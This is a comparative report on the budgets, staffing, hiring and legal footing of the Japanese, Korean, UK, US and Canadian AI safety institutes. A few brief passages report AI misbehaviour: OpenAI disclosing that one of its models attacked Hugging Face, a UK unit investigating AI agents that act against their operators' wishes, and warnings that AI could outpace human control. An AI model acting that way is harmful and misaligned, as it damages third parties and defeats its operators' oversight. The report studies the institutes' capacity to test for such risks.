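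Job security remains a problem. In January, J-AISI proposed offering people from the private sector stable employment instead of fixed-term contracts. The March rule instead limits contracts to five years in total, including renewals, and gives specialists no retirement allowance. Someone with a permanent job at a technology company would have to weigh a higher salary at J-AISI, if it offers one, against the need to find another job within five years.

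The annual report still described recruitment as difficult on 31 March, but the new rule had taken effect only four weeks earlier, so it was too soon to judge it. Higher salaries will also raise the institute's running costs. Paying 30 specialists the middle-grade salary of ¥13.2 million would cost ¥396 million (US$2.6 million) a year, slightly more than J-AISI's supplementary budget for fiscal 2024.

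### What secondment can and cannot provide

Secondment is a quick way to get people who know how the government works. The Cabinet Office began asking for officials in February and hoped the first would start in April. An official from the health ministry, for example, would already know which office regulates medical software and could involve its staff in drafting a guideline. An outside engineer might need months to build the same contacts.

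The LDP also saw secondment as training. It wanted every ministry to send someone because each needs its own experts in AI safety and security. On this view, when an official returns after two years, J-AISI loses a staff member but the ministry gains someone who can apply the institute's guidelines and may remain a useful contact.

The short terms are harder to justify for technical work. If an official needed six months to learn how to evaluate AI models, a one-year loan would leave six months of productive work and a two-year loan would leave 18. The institute would then have to train a successor. Frequent staff changes can also make test results harder to compare, because the people who built a test know its faults and why it is scored the way it is, and written instructions rarely cover all of this.

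Secondment therefore suits the administrative, liaison and guideline posts, which make up most of the Cabinet Office's list. It works poorly for a testing team unless the officials already have the skills. The five-year specialist contracts suit testing better, though they are not permanent.

J-AISI also wants to share researchers with universities, companies and national research institutes. It planned to start with RIKEN, AIST, the National Institute of Informatics and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. Researchers could join J-AISI without giving up their laboratories, and J-AISI could draw on their expertise for longer than on a ministry official's. J-AISI recognised that researchers would come only if the work helped their scientific careers.

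## Money and staff at Korea's institute

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with eight people from ETRI and seems to have had about 30 researchers by January 2026. In September 2026, a member of the National Assembly said that only six of its staff carried out technical evaluations. The most useful budget figure is the roughly ₩20 billion (US$14 million) in Ministry of Science and ICT funding for all AI safety work in 2026, but the institute's share of it is unclear.

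### From eight people to about 30

Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (May 2024) reports that science minister Lee Jong-ho announced a government plan to open the institute at ETRI. His ministry presented a staffing plan on 18 October. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, ten ETRI employees and an unstated number of people lent by other institutions would run the institute at first. About 20 recruits would join the ten ETRI employees from 2025. The institute would have three divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and safety technology, and offices in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul.

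The Asia Business Daily reported that only eight of the ten ETRI employees were in place at the launch on 27 November. The institute now aimed to have 18 people by January 2025 and eventually about 30. About two months is a short time to hire ten people through open competition, so some would probably have had to transfer from other parts of ETRI or come on loan. The first eight were already on ETRI's payroll, so the institute could open without much new money for salaries.

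The best evidence of later growth is the attendance at a four-day workshop in January 2026. The US State Department organised it at the institute's offices, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. 인공지능안전연구소 (2026), the institute's own notice, records about 30 of its researchers and 11 American participants. If that is accurate, the institute had at least about 30 researchers 14 months after it opened, which matches the original target.

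An attendance figure is weaker evidence than a staff list, however, because it leaves out anyone who didn't attend and may include ETRI researchers who work for the institute only part of the time. It also can't be converted into full-time equivalents.

On 12 November 2026, the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 members of the public who report AI errors and risks for the institute to check. They do not belong in a staff count, and adding them to the 30 researchers would make the institute look almost four times its actual size.

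### The six evaluators

The figure of six comes from Lee Jeong-heon, a National Assembly member for the ruling Democratic Party. The technology news site ZDNet Korea reported it on 28 September (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). Lee repeated it on 20 October during the Assembly's annual audit of ministries and public agencies (정, 2026, *'더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*).

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
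|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | 10, then about 30 | Plan for ETRI staff at the opening and after recruitment, without people on loan | The Asia Business Daily |
| 27 November 2024 | 8 | ETRI staff in place at the launch | The Asia Business Daily |
| 27 November 2024 | 18, then about 30 | Plan for January 2025 and for the longer term | The Asia Business Daily |
| 26–29 January 2026 | About 30 | The institute's researchers at a workshop | 인공지능안전연구소 |
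| 28 September 2026 | 6 | Technical evaluation staff | 김 |
| 20 October 2026 | 6 | Safety evaluation staff | 정 |

Evaluation is only one of the three planned divisions, so the last two rows do not mean that the institute shrank. The other researchers would work on policy or safety technology. If the institute still had about 30 people in September, one in five tested AI systems.

Lee compared Korea's six evaluators with 200 people in the UK, and 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), an article in a Korean business newspaper, added a figure of 34 for the United States. The British figure probably covers all staff, including managers and policy officials, and not just evaluators. The Japanese Cabinet Office counted more than 200 people in the whole UK institute, including about 90 specialists.

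On Lee's figures, the UK has 33 times as many evaluators as Korea. The UK institute has about seven times as many staff in total (more than 200 against about 30). It has 90 specialists, 15 times the number of Korean evaluators (six), although some of the specialists may do research other than testing. Korea is well behind on each measure, but the 33-fold figure exaggerates the gap.

The six evaluators also have a growing workload. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), an interview on 19 November 2026, the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it had assessed models from a government programme for Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. The institute had also helped check AI systems before Kakao, a Korean internet company, and the National Assembly began using them, and had studied the safety of AI agents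 with a research institute in Singapore.

Agents take longer to test than chatbots. An evaluator can test a chatbot by asking a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. For an agent, the evaluator has to build a simulated environment, let the agent use several tools there, and follow the task to its end. In a test of cyberattack skills, for instance, the evaluator would follow the agent from finding a weakness to entering the system and reaching its target. The director said longer tasks and repeated runs also raise the cost of computing, so the institute needs more money for each test as well as more people.

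### Who lends staff

ETRI is the only institution confirmed to have lent staff to the institute. The October 2024 plan mentioned people on loan from other institutions but did not name them, and "institutions" could mean ministries, public agencies or research institutes. The launch report counted only the eight people from ETRI. Neither article mentions civil servants from the science ministry or any other working at the institute, and the plan is not evidence that staff from other institutions arrived.

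The Korean institute can borrow researchers from ETRI's own laboratories, two of which work on AI. J-AISI has borrowed staff from ministries or agencies and wants them mainly for coordination and administration. ETRI's researchers are more likely than ministry officials to have the skills for testing, and they don't have to learn a second employer's rules on pay or confidential data.

Borrowing researchers from ETRI also takes them away from its laboratories, which may need them back when a project falls behind. These transfers reflect a change in ETRI's priorities but don't add to its total staff, so growth in the Korean institute's staff count represents new capacity only when it comes from recruitment.

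### What the budget figures cover

In October 2025, the director said he expected what *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) calls "sharply increased funding in 2026". He planned to spend it on more testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Korea's 2026 fiscal year had not yet begun, so he was probably referring to the draft budget. Without the 2025 figure, the amount is unclear, since doubling either ₩2 billion or ₩10 billion would be a sharp increase.

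The government's draft budget for 2027 gives the ministry ₩27.4 billion (US$19.3 million) for AI safety and trust, about 36% more than in 2026. Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party member, obtained the figures from the ministry, and 박 (2026) reported them on 6 October in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The increase implies a 2026 budget of roughly ₩20.1 billion (US$14.2 million).

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
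|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | A sharp increase | The institute's funding, as its director expected it in October 2025 | Yoo |
| 2026 | About ₩20.1 billion (US$14.2 million) | All AI safety and trust work funded by the science ministry, calculated from the 2027 draft | 박 |
| 2027 | ₩27.4 billion (US$19.3 million) | The same work, in the government's draft budget | 박 |

The ministry's figures include funding for safety evaluation, red-teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave), measures against deepfakes, and assessments of ethics and social impact. The institute does some of this work, but universities, companies and other agencies may receive part of the money.

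The institute's budget could also be higher than ₩20.1 billion, because ETRI may pay its permanent researchers from its general government funding, which the ministry could classify as ordinary research spending.

The institute's salaries probably take up only a small part of the ministry's safety budget. If 30 people cost a hypothetical ₩100 million each per year, including pensions and other charges, the payroll would be ₩3 billion (US$2.1 million), or about 15% of the 2026 figure. The rest would go to other things, such as research projects, equipment or work by other organisations.

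The safety institute's budget is easy to confuse with that of the National AI Research Institute, because their Korean names are similar (AI안전연구소 for short and 국가AI연구소). The research institute had ₩40 billion (US$28.1 million) for 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI연구소 6월 대전 개소…'AI 연구동료' 시범운영*. It was due to open in Daejeon in June 2026 and to help scientists use AI in their research.

The other figure is much smaller. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov’t barely dips toe*, an article from September 2026, found only two government AI projects that year that directly addressed the technology's possible harms. The Korea Media and Communications Commission ran both, with about ₩1.4 billion (US$1.0 million) in total. A ministry official told the newspaper that the 2027 draft contained more such projects if those on safety and reliability were also counted.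 Korea's 2026 spending on AI risks could therefore be either ₩1.4 billion or ₩20.1 billion, depending largely on how it is defined.

### Running costs and projects

At the institute's launch, its director said that the government had already set aside money for measures against deepfakes in 2025 and that safety evaluations on the subject would follow.

The institute's next large expense may be a building or a computer room. It has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that an AI system that misbehaves during a test cannot damage other systems. Korean companies would share the facility, and the institute would supply the computing equipment and test tools. In the November 2026 interview, the director did not give a cost or say whether the government had agreed.

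If the government pays for the facility, the institute's budget could jump one year and fall the next, much as J-AISI's supplementary money has done. The institute would not gain evaluators unless the government also paid for people to run the facility.

The institute hopes to open a website in early 2027 for reporting AI risks. The site may be cheap to build compared with a test facility, but staff will have to answer reports or pass them to the right agency for as long as it exists.

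### How ETRI affects hiring, pay and control of the money

ETRI's *Organization* page lists the institute alongside the research laboratories, and lists ETRI's planning and administration divisions separately. The institute can presumably rely on those divisions for payroll, contracts and accounts instead of hiring its own administrators.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. The institute looks for people who can write safety policy, test language models and handle attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also asks for experience with safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare, and enough English for technical discussions. That is a wide range for a staff of about 30, so each specialist who leaves may take the institute's only expertise in a field.

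ETRI's hiring rules depend partly on the National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST), which oversees Korea's state research institutes. In January 2026, NST announced that it would end blind hiring, in which recruiters do not see details such as an applicant's university. It also planned to use special recruitment, outside the standard competitions, more often. Both changes were to begin in March, and new bonuses for outstanding researchers and teams were to start in July.

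Both changes could help the safety institute. An institute can judge a scientist more easily when it knows where and with whom they have worked, and special recruitment may be faster than a general competition. But the changes apply to state research institutes in general, so the safety institute gains no advantage over ETRI's other laboratories. In Japan, by contrast, IPA wrote a separate pay scale for J-AISI's specialists.

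Pay was already a concern at the launch. The Asia Business Daily reported that salaries at the UK institute reached ₩200 million (US$141,000) a year, which made it easier to attract good people. That is close to the top of J-AISI's specialist scale (US$137,000). A large raise for the Korean institute's staff alone would be awkward for ETRI, because colleagues in its other AI laboratories may have similar qualifications.

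ETRI's funding system is changing too. Under the Project-Based System (PBS), researchers at Korean state institutes had to win projects to cover part of their salaries and costs. The government decided to abolish PBS, and at the 2025 parliamentary audit NST's chairman presented reforms to follow it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NST Chairman Kim Youngsik* (2025).

PBS suits a testing body poorly because evaluators who have to compete for projects spend time on proposals, and they may find it hard to drop a funded project when the government needs an urgent test of a new model. More stable funding would make it easier to switch to urgent tests, but it would also give more influence to whoever divides ETRI's general funds. The institute would therefore still depend on its host unless the ministry reserved an amount for it.

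At the audit on 20 October 2026, Assembly members complained that researchers had seen little benefit from the measures meant to replace PBS. The ministry's head of research policy promised improvements and admitted that officials had not communicated enough when they designed the new system.

### The AI Basic Act and the action plan

Until the AI Basic Act took effect, the institute was based on the plan that the ministry presented to a government committee on information and communications in October 2024. The act combined 19 bills, according to the OECD.

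Being written into law makes the institute harder to abolish in a reorganisation, but its budget still depends on what the government and the Assembly agree each year. The act also did not quickly separate the institute from its host. At the October 2026 audit, nine months after the act took effect, Lee Jeong-heon still described it as ETRI's institute.

The institute also cannot approve or stop the release of an AI system. Its director said its job is to provide evidence that companies and the government can use to make decisions. It therefore has no fixed number of applications that might help it justify a certain number of evaluators. Developers can refuse to let it test a model before release, so hiring more evaluators would not by itself lead to more tests. The director wants to improve access through diplomacy and new rules.

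*대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee and Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), the AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, sets out the government's wider priorities in twelve strategic areas, including computing, AI models, skilled workers, regulatory reform and defence. None of the areas has safety in its title, although those for society and for international initiatives could include the institute's work. The list alone does not show how large the government wants the institute to become.

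The 2027 draft budget, which the government sent to the Assembly seven months after the plan appeared, gives a better indication of priorities. It would raise the science ministry's safety and trust budget by about 36% and its spending on AI models, computing and data by 116%. The ministry would then spend 224 times as much on models, computing and data as on safety, up from about 141 times in 2026 and 36 times in 2024.

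### Criticism of the staff shortage

Critics raised the staff shortage on the institute's first day. The Asia Business Daily linked it to the decision to make the institute part of ETRI, and compared the eight people in Pangyo with about 130 at the UK institute. The only response it reported was a plan to grow to 18 people and then to about 30. The director spoke mainly about helping Korean companies abroad and said the institute would not act as a regulator.

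The institute seems to have reached 30 staff by January 2026, but critics objected again that autumn, citing a figure of six evaluators. The original target counted everyone at the institute, so the government could meet it without building a large testing team. In the meantime, the UK institute had grown from about 130 people to more than 200.

The government's response so far concerns AI safety in general. 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) reported after the audit on 6 October that the science ministry would announce safety measures in December. Two weeks later, Lee Jeong-heon directly asked for more staff at the institute. 정 recorded ministry officials' replies that day on computer security and research funding, but none to Lee's request.

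The director has since said that he wants specialist companies to take on some fields of safety evaluation. He told 김 in November that the institute could not carry out every evaluation itself, because testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals requires different expertise from testing whether it encourages addiction in teenagers.

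## Money and staff in the UK, the US and Canada

The UK institute has about £66 million (US$87 million) a year and more than 200 staff. The US centre received US$10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, and seems to have a little over 30 people. Canada's institute gets an average of C$10 million (US$7.2 million) a year, but three organisations share the work, so its staff are hard to count.

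### The UK's annual budget and multi-year totals

The UK's AI Security Institute lists its annual budget on its website as £66 million "per financial year". Three other figures are also quoted for the institute, £100 million, £240 million and £360 million. These cover several years or an unstated period, and they probably overlap.

In its April 2026 comparison, Japan's Cabinet Office lists £100 million as the institute's "initial budget". The term seems to mean start-up money, not a sum Parliament voted for one fiscal year. It is probably the £100 million the UK government promised the taskforce in 2023, some of which may have stayed with DSIT.

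The £240 million comes from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. DSIT's settlement included £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million of this would go to the institute. The article's account of the settlement does not give the number of years this money covers. The settlement for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, comes from the same review and runs from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. If the institute's money covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million (US$79 million) a year.

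A comparison by the Associated Press, published by ABC News in November 2026, fits that reading. The agency put the US centre's US$10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of about US$80 million, or £61 million at the average exchange rate for 2025. If the UK budget were £66 million, the US share would be closer to one-ninth. "About one-eighth" is too imprecise to show which figure is right, but the annual budget is evidently between £60 million and £66 million. The gap may be money from another source, or the £66 million may date from before the new settlement began.

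In September 2026, an opinion piece in Mint credited the institute with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million probably pays for the annual budgets from 2026 onwards, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

The £360 million figure is the hardest to explain. The New York Times reported it in May 2026 without giving the years or a breakdown, and The Indian Express ran the same report. The £100 million and the £240 million add up to £340 million, which is £20 million short. Six years at £60 million would make £360 million. The £240 million plus another £120 million that the chancellor announced in October 2026 would also make £360 million, but The New York Times published its figure five months before that announcement.

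The £360 million must include money for future years, because spread over the two and a half years between the institute's launch and the article, it would come to £144 million a year, more than twice the amount on the institute's website.

### The extra £120 million from October 2026

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million (US$158 million) for the institute on 24 October, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget four days later included it. The Treasury did not say how long the money must last, though it gave a period or a yearly amount for other items in the same package, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for the AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs.

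The government has not said how many years the £120 million covers, and the annual budget depends heavily on this. Including its usual £66 million a year, the institute would have £186 million if it spent the new money in one year, £106 million a year over three years, or £96 million a year over four. Until the government publishes a schedule, £66 million remains the better figure for comparisons.

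The money at least seems to be new. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a commentary by the British technology trade association techUK, distinguishes the Budget's new money for AI security from the existing money it repackaged for quantum technology. The association had asked for more funding for the institute, so it had reason to check. The Associated Press does not appear to have counted any of the £120 million yet. Its 30 November report on WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), still put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

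The institute gets less than a third of the money the Budget set aside for AI security, which techUK puts at more than £415 million. This includes £165 million to protect against biological threats, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems. Professional Security also mentions £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' wishes. The unit's subject is close to the institute's, but the Budget lists the unit separately, so its £40 million is not part of the institute's total.

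### What the UK budget leaves out

Besides the £66 million, the institute has priority access to computers in two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, which it values at more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers also use this equipment, so adding its value to the institute's budget would make no sense. But an institute without such access would have to buy or rent its computing, which can be a large part of the cost of testing.

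Money also cannot guarantee access to AI models. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. The UK Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" and that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The funding claim is plausible among the five institutes compared here, but it does not address access, because developers can refuse to let the UK institute test their models, as they can in Korea.

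### A new host for the UK institute

The institute's host changed in 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and his government decided to disband DSIT. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office.

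Members of the House of Lords worried that the reorganisation would disrupt the institute. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko expected it to take 12 months and asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, confirmed the institute's new home and said that UKRI's £9.22 billion budget would continue. The article mentions no promise of a specific amount for the institute.

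The move will make the institute's spending harder to follow. DSIT (2026) published accounts on 14 July that cover April 2025 to March 2026, the last full fiscal year before the move. For 2026/27, the institute's costs may be split between two hosts. If the new office also takes over payroll or legal work that DSIT used to do for the institute, the published budget could rise or fall even if the amount of testing stays the same.

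Burnham has since given the institute more to do. On 30 November it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a warning from its two directors. Reuters quoted passages from the letter in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published in The Straits Times. Those passages cover the limits of current safety techniques and the prospect of AI systems building their successors, but not money or staff.

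The same week, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would share its expertise with other countries and publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The chancellor had announced the £120 million a month earlier, so it is unclear whether he had budgeted for this work.

### One hundred or two hundred people

The Japanese Cabinet Office counted more than 200 people at the UK institute in September 2025, and its paper gives a target of 300. In May 2026, the New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees". If both figures covered the whole staff, the institute would have lost about half its people in eight months while its funding held steady.

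More likely, the newspaper used the institute's own figure of more than 100 technical staff and called them employees. That would also fit the Japanese count of about 90 experts in September 2025, if the number grew to just over 100 by the following summer.

The New York Times described the 100 as people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. This does not quite match the institute's own account, which mentions national security experience under its policy, operations and strategy teams. But a codebreaker can move into a technical job, and the newspaper may have been describing the institute in general. More than 200 is still the best estimate of the whole staff.

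Growth seems to have slowed since then. The institute had about 130 people in November 2024, according to the Korean press, and more than 200 ten months later. Lee Jeong-heon, the Korean lawmaker, still gave the figure as 200 in September 2026, though he may have taken it from an older source. On these figures, the institute was about 100 people short of its target. The counts are not in full-time equivalents and do not show how many staff are on loan from other parts of government.

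Pay is one obstacle to recruitment. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000 (US$191,000) a year, according to the New York Times, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to work there. Some called their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay for their whole careers. If they leave, the institute will have to replace them as well as hire for new positions.

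The £120 million could pay for the growth. A hundred more people at the top salary of £145,000 would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and other employer costs. Spread evenly over four years, the new money would provide £30 million a year, enough for the salaries and some of the computing the new staff would need. The Treasury described the money as support for testing, research and technical standards, and did not link it to a number of posts.

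### Three years at US$10 million

The US centre's budget has not changed since it opened. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the centre had received US$10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The three-year total of US$30 million would fund the UK institute for about four months.

The first of these budgets covered more of the institute's needs than the others did. Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023, a month before the Commerce Department announced the institute, and it took time to appoint a director and recruit staff. If a new office spends US$10 million in its first year, the same amount may be too little later, when it has to cover a full staff and more expensive tests.

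In November 2026, after fiscal 2027 had begun, the Associated Press still gave the budget as US$10 million a year. It did not name a fiscal year, so the figure could be the latest allocation or the previous year's. Either way, there is no sign of an increase.

NIST probably covers some of the centre's costs from its own budget, but this would not close much of the gap with the UK, whose institute also has a large government host.

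### H.R. 9363 and the US$100 million amendment

The Commerce Department created the centre and could presumably close it without a vote in Congress. H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill by Republican representative Jay Obernolte, would give the centre a basis in law and US$20 million a year. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026 as part of a package on AI.

Obernolte thinks the centre needs far more. At the committee's session on the bill, he proposed an amendment to raise the amount to US$100 million a year, to reflect the extra work Congress would expect of the centre. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. Because the committee never voted on the amendment, its withdrawal is weak evidence of how much support a larger budget would have.

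He returned to the figure at a hearing in July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government found it hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come for limited tours of duty, a phrase some of the UK institute's staff also used. FedScoop did not report that Kratsios endorsed either US$20 million or US$100 million.

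Even if the bill becomes law, the centre may not receive the full amount. A US law that sets up a programme usually authorises spending up to a certain level. Congress decides each year, in a separate appropriation, how much to provide, and it often provides less. The US$10 million is therefore best treated as what the centre actually gets, and the US$20 million as a likely ceiling.

The committee has approved the bill, but the full House and the Senate must both pass it before the president can sign it. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again. The US$100 million amendment has no formal status unless someone proposes it again.

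US$20 million would double the centre's budget but leave it at less than a quarter of the UK institute's £66 million. US$100 million would exceed that £66 million, but perhaps not the UK institute's budget once the extra £120 million is included.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties with the White House might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding.

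### Staff and departures at the US centre

The centre had about 30 staff in 2024 and planned to grow to 80, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The only later figure is 34, which the Korean newspaper 이데일리 gave in 2026. This probably covers all staff and not just evaluators, like the newspaper's figure of 200 for the UK, which suggests that the centre has hardly grown in two years.

The flat budget helps to explain why the centre has 34 staff rather than the target of 80. Its US$10 million comes to about US$294,000 per person, which has to cover computing, travel and contracts as well as pay. With 80 staff, it would be US$125,000 per person, about a third less than the top salary alone at the UK institute. The centre could have reached 80 only with extra money from NIST or with staff paid by another agency. At the present cost per person, the US$20 million in H.R. 9363 would support 68 people,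 12 short of the target.

Some of the 34 may be detailees, or staff seconded from other agencies. The Japanese and Korean figures don't separate seconded staff from permanent staff, so either could overstate how many people its institute can afford to employ itself.

The administration planned to move three of the centre's 34 staff, all senior officials, to the White House in October 2026. They are only 9% of the staff, but losing them all at once could affect such a small organisation disproportionately. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The Commerce Department might then still employ these officials and count them as its staff while the White House set their priorities.

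The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The Associated Press mentions other departures but gives no number, so the figure of 34 may already be out of date.

Over the same period, the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Staff losses or a political decision to keep the results private could explain the halt in publication. The lack of reports is not in itself evidence that the centre has stopped testing.

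### Canada's five-year promise

Canada committed C$50 million (US$36 million) over five years, but it is unclear when the five years began. The government announced the money at the institute's launch in November 2024, less than five months before the end of fiscal 2024–25. The money runs until March 2029 if that fiscal year counts as the first, or until March 2030 if the five years began in April 2025.

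The average of C$10 million could also be far from the actual yearly budgets. If, for example, the government planned to spend C$4 million in the first year, then C$8 million, C$12 million and finally C$13 million in each of the last two years, the total would still be C$50 million. But the average would be two and a half times the first year's budget, and too low from the third year on.

The C$2 million for cybersecurity research and the C$1 million partnership with the UK institute, both announced later, would raise the total by 6% if neither comes from money that the government had already committed.

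Canada's staff are harder to count than those of the UK or the US because of how its institute works. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Canada with Singapore and South Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and the wider research community, and the UK with the US as countries where the government builds its own ability to test AI. An institute on the Canadian model can support a lot of research with a small office, so a low staff count would not necessarily mean little work.

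The 13 projects at the National Research Council are the closest measure of the institute's size outside ISED, but they are not a staff count. If each project took up half the time of two scientists, the council would contribute 13 full-time equivalents, and ISED's staff list might include none of them. A useful Canadian total would have to list staff at the ISED office and the council separately, and leave out the university researchers whom CIFAR funds.

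### The figures for the three institutes

The table gives only annual amounts, so it leaves out the £100 million, the £360 million and the extra £120 million. A dash means there is no figure to enter.

| Institute | Date | Annual money | Staff | What the figures count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | September 2025 | – | More than 200 | All staff, including about 90 experts | Japan's Cabinet Office |
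| UK | 2026 to 2030, probably | About £60 million (US$79 million) | – | £240 million divided by an assumed four years | Civil Service World |
| UK | May 2026 | – | Roughly 100 | "Employees", probably only technical staff | The Indian Express |
| UK | June 2026 | £66 million (US$87 million) | More than 100 | Funding per financial year; technical staff only | AI Security Institute |
| US | 2024 | US$10 million | About 30 | Fiscal 2024 budget; staff, with a target of 80 | Japan's Cabinet Office |
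| US | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | US$10 million in each year | – | Money the centre received | FedScoop |
| US | 2026 | – | 34 | Probably all staff | 이데일리 |
| US | November 2026 | US$10 million | – | Annual allocation, fiscal year not stated | ABC News |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$10 million (US$7.2 million) | – | Average of C$50 million over five years | Government of Canada |

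## In-house evaluation and outside work: how each institute divides its money

An AI safety institute can spend money on its own staff, computers and test equipment, on contracts with companies or other agencies, and on grants to outside researchers. Testing models in-house takes staff and computing. The institute decides what work a contractor does, while researchers propose their own projects for a grant.

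The UK's grants and the uses of Japan's ¥8.8 billion are the best documented parts of the five institutes' spending. Most of the other entries below are inferences. The pay figures for Korea and the UK are calculated from assumed or advertised salaries.

| Institute | Own staff | Computing and test equipment | Contracted work | Research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 20 full-time staff, payroll unknown | Studies for a testbed, no confirmed purchase | Probably most of the ¥8.8 billion | None identified |
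| Korea | Perhaps ₩3 billion a year | Has asked for a test facility | Planned, amount unknown | None identified |
| UK | About £14 million to £37 million a year | Priority access to public computers, own spending unknown | One contract worth £5 million | Schemes worth £9 million, plus an unknown part of a £27 million joint fund |
| US | Probably most of its US$10 million a year | Unknown | Unknown | None identified |
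| Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Projects at the National Research Council, amount unknown | Through CIFAR, with only C$1 million identified |

### What the ¥8.8 billion pays for

The Cabinet Office lists four uses for Japan's fiscal 2025 supplementary money but gives no amount for any of them.

| Use | Intended result | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Ways for companies to check that AI output, mainly in Japanese, is safe | Companies under contract, at least in part |
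| AI agents | Safety guidelines and checking tools | Companies build the tools, and J-AISI apparently writes the guide |
| Robots that work alongside people | Research, guidelines and preparation for international standards | AIST, under contract |
| Testbed | Studies on testing advanced models, agents and physical AI in advance | Not stated |

None of the four uses is staff pay. Even if all 20 of J-AISI's full-time staff earned ¥20.55 million, the top of the new specialist scale, their salaries would come to ¥411 million a year, less than 5% of the total. The money for at least two of the four uses goes to outside contracts.

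The money may not buy much equipment either. The Cabinet Office's aims include a dedicated testbed and computing resources, but the measure it lists is a survey to prepare for the testbed. J-AISI could still have to request money to buy or rent the computers after finishing the survey.

Ministries seem to have requested ¥680 million for AI agent security in fiscal 2026, before the supplementary budget funded much the same work instead. That request is the only evidence of how large any part of the ¥8.8 billion is. If the cost stayed the same, agent security would account for about 8% of the total. Robot research at AIST could then account for a large share, since experiments with robots need laboratories and machines as well as researchers, but no published amount confirms this.

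### From IPA to private contractors

Under METI's plan for the BRIDGE money, which covers the work on agents and benchmarks, IPA pays "private companies and others" for five tasks:

- a survey of security problems in systems where several AI agents work together
- tools for checking the safety of such systems in healthcare, robotics and other fields
- datasets for training and evaluating AI models
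- a program that runs the evaluations and checks whether the benchmarks are valid
- a study of how Japan could certify AI systems as safe

METI set targets of one guide for developers and users of AI agents, one checking tool, three datasets and one evaluation program. The guide is not among the contractors' tasks, so J-AISI's own staff will probably write it and contractors will make the other five products.

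Each dataset has two parts. Developers train a model on one set of questions and answers, then test it on a second set of similar questions. The topics include bias, false information, data leaks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, as well as specialist fields such as law and healthcare. Because the two sets are similar, a model may score well by learning the style of the questions without becoming safer in other situations.

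METI's plan doesn't name the contractors or give the value of any contract. IPA awards the contracts, so its procurement notices are where to look for this information. Until someone matches those notices to the plan, nobody outside the government can tell whether the work went to a few large technology companies or to many small ones.

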